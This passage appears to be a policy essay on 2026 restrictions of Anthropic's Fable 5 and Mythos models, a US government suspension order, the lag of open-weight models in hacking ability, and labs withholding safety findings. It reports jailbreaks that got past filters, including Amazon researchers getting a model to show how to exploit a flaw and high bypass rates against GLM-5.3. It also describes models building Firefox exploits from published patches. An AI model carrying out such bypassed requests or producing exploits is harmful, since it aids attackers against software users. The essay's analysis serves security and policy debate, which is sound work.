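The public waited nine weeks for a filtered version. A week before its release, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have strong enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It later said it had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch. The public record does not show what changed in that last week, so outsiders had to trust the company's judgement that the filters were ready.

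The October arrangement is fairer than the April one because people can apply instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### Washington steps in

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check everybody's nationality at once, so it switched off both models for all users.

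The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got past the filters and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that those models could also do them. In effect, Anthropic argued that the bypass added no additional risk. Defenders of open weights often make the same argument for their own releases.

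In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It added that if everyone had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would halt. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

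Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming work. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The department lifted the order four days later. The new filter did not check users' nationality, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had addressed the department's concerns, particularly about foreigners.

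By then OpenAI faced restrictions too. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the White House's request to limit GPT-5.6 the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. OpenAI argued that this process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users including defenders and foreign partners.

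Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, whereas Anthropic had received an order. GPT-5.6 became available to everyone on 9 July, after further government tests. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out compulsory licensing. But the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree to a voluntary request.

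In both cases, someone who did not sell AI models helped make the decision, which removes the labs' conflict of interest. But the government did not publish the test that either company had to pass, and customers had nobody to appeal to. Even if officials were right about the danger, every other developer had to guess what would trigger the next order.

### Rivals and foreign users

The interruptions led some of the largest companies to work on another common standard. Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of *jailbreaks*, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Under the draft, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the method. These criteria are sensible, and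 the first is a test of marginal risk. But the companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would be applied to, and Anthropic hoped it would become a basis for industry-wide rules.

The order affected foreign users more directly. Any company outside the United States that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight because of a decision in which its own government had no say. When the order ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the order as part of an effort to treat the best AI systems as national security assets, and a foreign buyer could reasonably conclude that it might happen again.

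Governments had meanwhile begun to plan for restriction to fail. In late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought the abilities behind such attacks could be kept from malicious users, and agreed with them. That judgement was fair for finding flaws, given what Epoch AI had found about older models, but a few months early for building exploits.

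### How long the restriction lasted

The head start ended in stages. By 17 September, a US government agency had tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". If so, the head start lasted a little over five months.

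Anthropic has an interest in stressing the danger of a free competitor, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that GLM-5.3 may not have caught up completely. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before mid-September is February or March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

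A clearer match came in November, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the UK's AISI, reports that on three simulated networks it did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, though neither completed the institute's hardest simulation. Since Mythos 5 was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, people outside Anthropic's programme waited between five and eight months for an unrestricted equivalent. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. The first open ones arrived near the early end of that range or before it.

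### Why estimates of the lag differ

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about three months to almost ten. On 3 December the researcher Sebastian Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, using general scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Earlier, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used the same company's index to calculate a gap of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, down from almost ten months in December 2024. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's own general index and averaged the gap over the first part of 2026.

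Open models tend to lag further behind on longer tasks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found them about four months behind on narrow hacking tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks. A model that can solve each step separately may still lose track over a hundred steps. General indexes contain many short questions, so they can understate the lag that matters to an attacker trying to compromise a whole network.

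Public test scores also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on benchmarks anyone can download, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, or may have concentrated on the skills that well-known tests measure.

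The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counted only models the public could use, while Epoch AI's hacking index included Mythos Preview from April, when about 50 organisations had it. Mythos Preview was also an unusually large jump, so an open model would have fallen further behind in hacking that month even if it had kept exactly to the old trend.

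The right figure therefore depends on the policy. The six-to-seven-month figure, or the results of long private tests, are more useful for deciding whether to withhold a hacking model, because they come closest to what an attacker would do. The three-month figure is more useful to a start-up asking how much worse its free model is at everyday work. Neither figure measures how long a lab can keep an unreleased model to itself, which outsiders cannot observe.

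Under the earlier calculation, a six-month lag is long enough to make a delay worthwhile if defenders use it well. Mythos Preview was also far harder to copy than GPT-2. But by November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared, maintainers had not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### What attackers do with open models

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but the non-profit SaferAI reached a similar result with the previous version. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

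Another experiment showed that patches can help attackers. Programmers often publish a repair to an open-source program before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the change to work out what was wrong. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 such repairs for Firefox. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the model built working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and that a victim would only have had to click once. Fixing thousands of flaws, as Glasswing's partners have tried to do, could therefore create thousands of short opportunities for attackers. Delivering repairs sooner after they are published would help protect users, whichever model an attacker used.

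Evidence from real attacks is thinner. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

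The timing fits the argument against open weights, since the rise began the month the US government assessed GLM-5.3. But attackers also used resold access to closed models, and the public account does not separate the attacks by type of model. A ban on open weights would not have stopped the resellers. A lab can close a reseller's account once it notices the reselling, whereas Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.3. That remains the strongest practical difference between closed and open releases, though it depends on how quickly labs notice.

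### What open models have made possible

Open weights helped defenders during the same months. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, The Next Web reported. A company under attack may have to show a model malicious code, which a closed model's filters can wrongly flag as an attempt to write malware. The company may also not want to send evidence of the breach to another company's servers. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

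Open weights also help researchers. AISI, which has repeatedly warned about the risks of open-weight models, lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research among their benefits. Epoch AI's Firefox study, for example, revealed a weakness that defenders can now correct. Fable 5's filters are designed to block requests to build exploits, so independent researchers would have needed Anthropic's approval to run the same test on its models.

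The events of June also strengthened the case for national independence. A hospital in Germany or a bank in India that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not lose it when the US government issues an order. This independence is only partial, because the best open models are Chinese and their developers could stop publishing new versions, but users would keep the versions they have and could continue to modify them.

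Nobody has measured these benefits and the harm from attacks on the same scale. Attacks produce victims and reports to the authorities, while a breach that an open model helped stop may never become public.

### Findings the labs keep to themselves

Security researchers usually withhold the details of a flaw until 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. Anthropic follows this convention and also publishes a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the details, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The hash reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the company has not changed them.

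Safety research has no comparable deadline. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One of its sources said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to Google DeepMind replied that the company did not block papers on security flaws and gave affected companies time to fix them first.

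Those accounts came from unnamed people and concern one lab. The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic are firmer evidence because METR itself disclosed them. None of this shows how much safety research stays unpublished, since nobody outside the labs has a list of their studies.

The labs have some good reasons to withhold findings. A full description of a filter helps people evade it, and a jailbreak is most dangerous before the developer has fixed it. Anthropic takes this concern seriously enough that it promised in June to let government testers examine its safeguards before a broad release and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Other likely reasons serve the public less well. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, which gives a company reason to hide it from competitors. A bad result can embarrass a company or attract the attention of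 its opponents' lawyers. Writing a careful paper also takes weeks that the researchers could spend on the next model.

When labs withhold findings, outside researchers repeat work that a lab has already done, or build on a method that a lab knows to be flawed. The results that labs do publish can also give a false impression of safety. If a lab ran ten tests of its monitoring and published only the four that went well, the papers could all be accurate and still leave readers too confident. Schneier's complaint about Glasswing was similar, because nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the examples it chose were typical.

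The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, offers something between publication and secrecy. In March 2025 it announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and worrying abilities. One lab can then warn the others about a new jailbreak without telling attackers. But the members remained reluctant to discuss distillation, which suggests that the agreement had not overcome their lawyers' fears.

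The Forum's members also share these warnings only with each other. A university laboratory or a start-up that adapts an open model may face the same jailbreak without receiving the warning. The Forum could reduce that gap by publishing each warning once its members have fixed the problem, as security researchers do with software flaws.

### No second 2026 to compare

Nobody knows what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been available to everyone from April. GPT-5.5's uneventful release is weak evidence because GPT-5.5 was clearly worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits. The flaws that Glasswing's partners repaired might have led to serious attacks, or criminals might never have found them. It is also unclear whether attacks would have risen in the autumn if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private, since attackers could also buy access to closed models.

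Much of the missing information is in the labs' own records, including how many hacking requests their filters blocked, how often somebody got through, and which accounts belonged to resellers. Anthropic also knows which organisations joined Glasswing in April and which had to wait until June. An independent investigator could compare how often hackers broke into the two groups that summer. The comparison would be imperfect, because Anthropic did not choose the first group at random, but it would be better evidence than counting flaws. The investigator would need the names of the organisations that joined in June, which Anthropic has declined to give.
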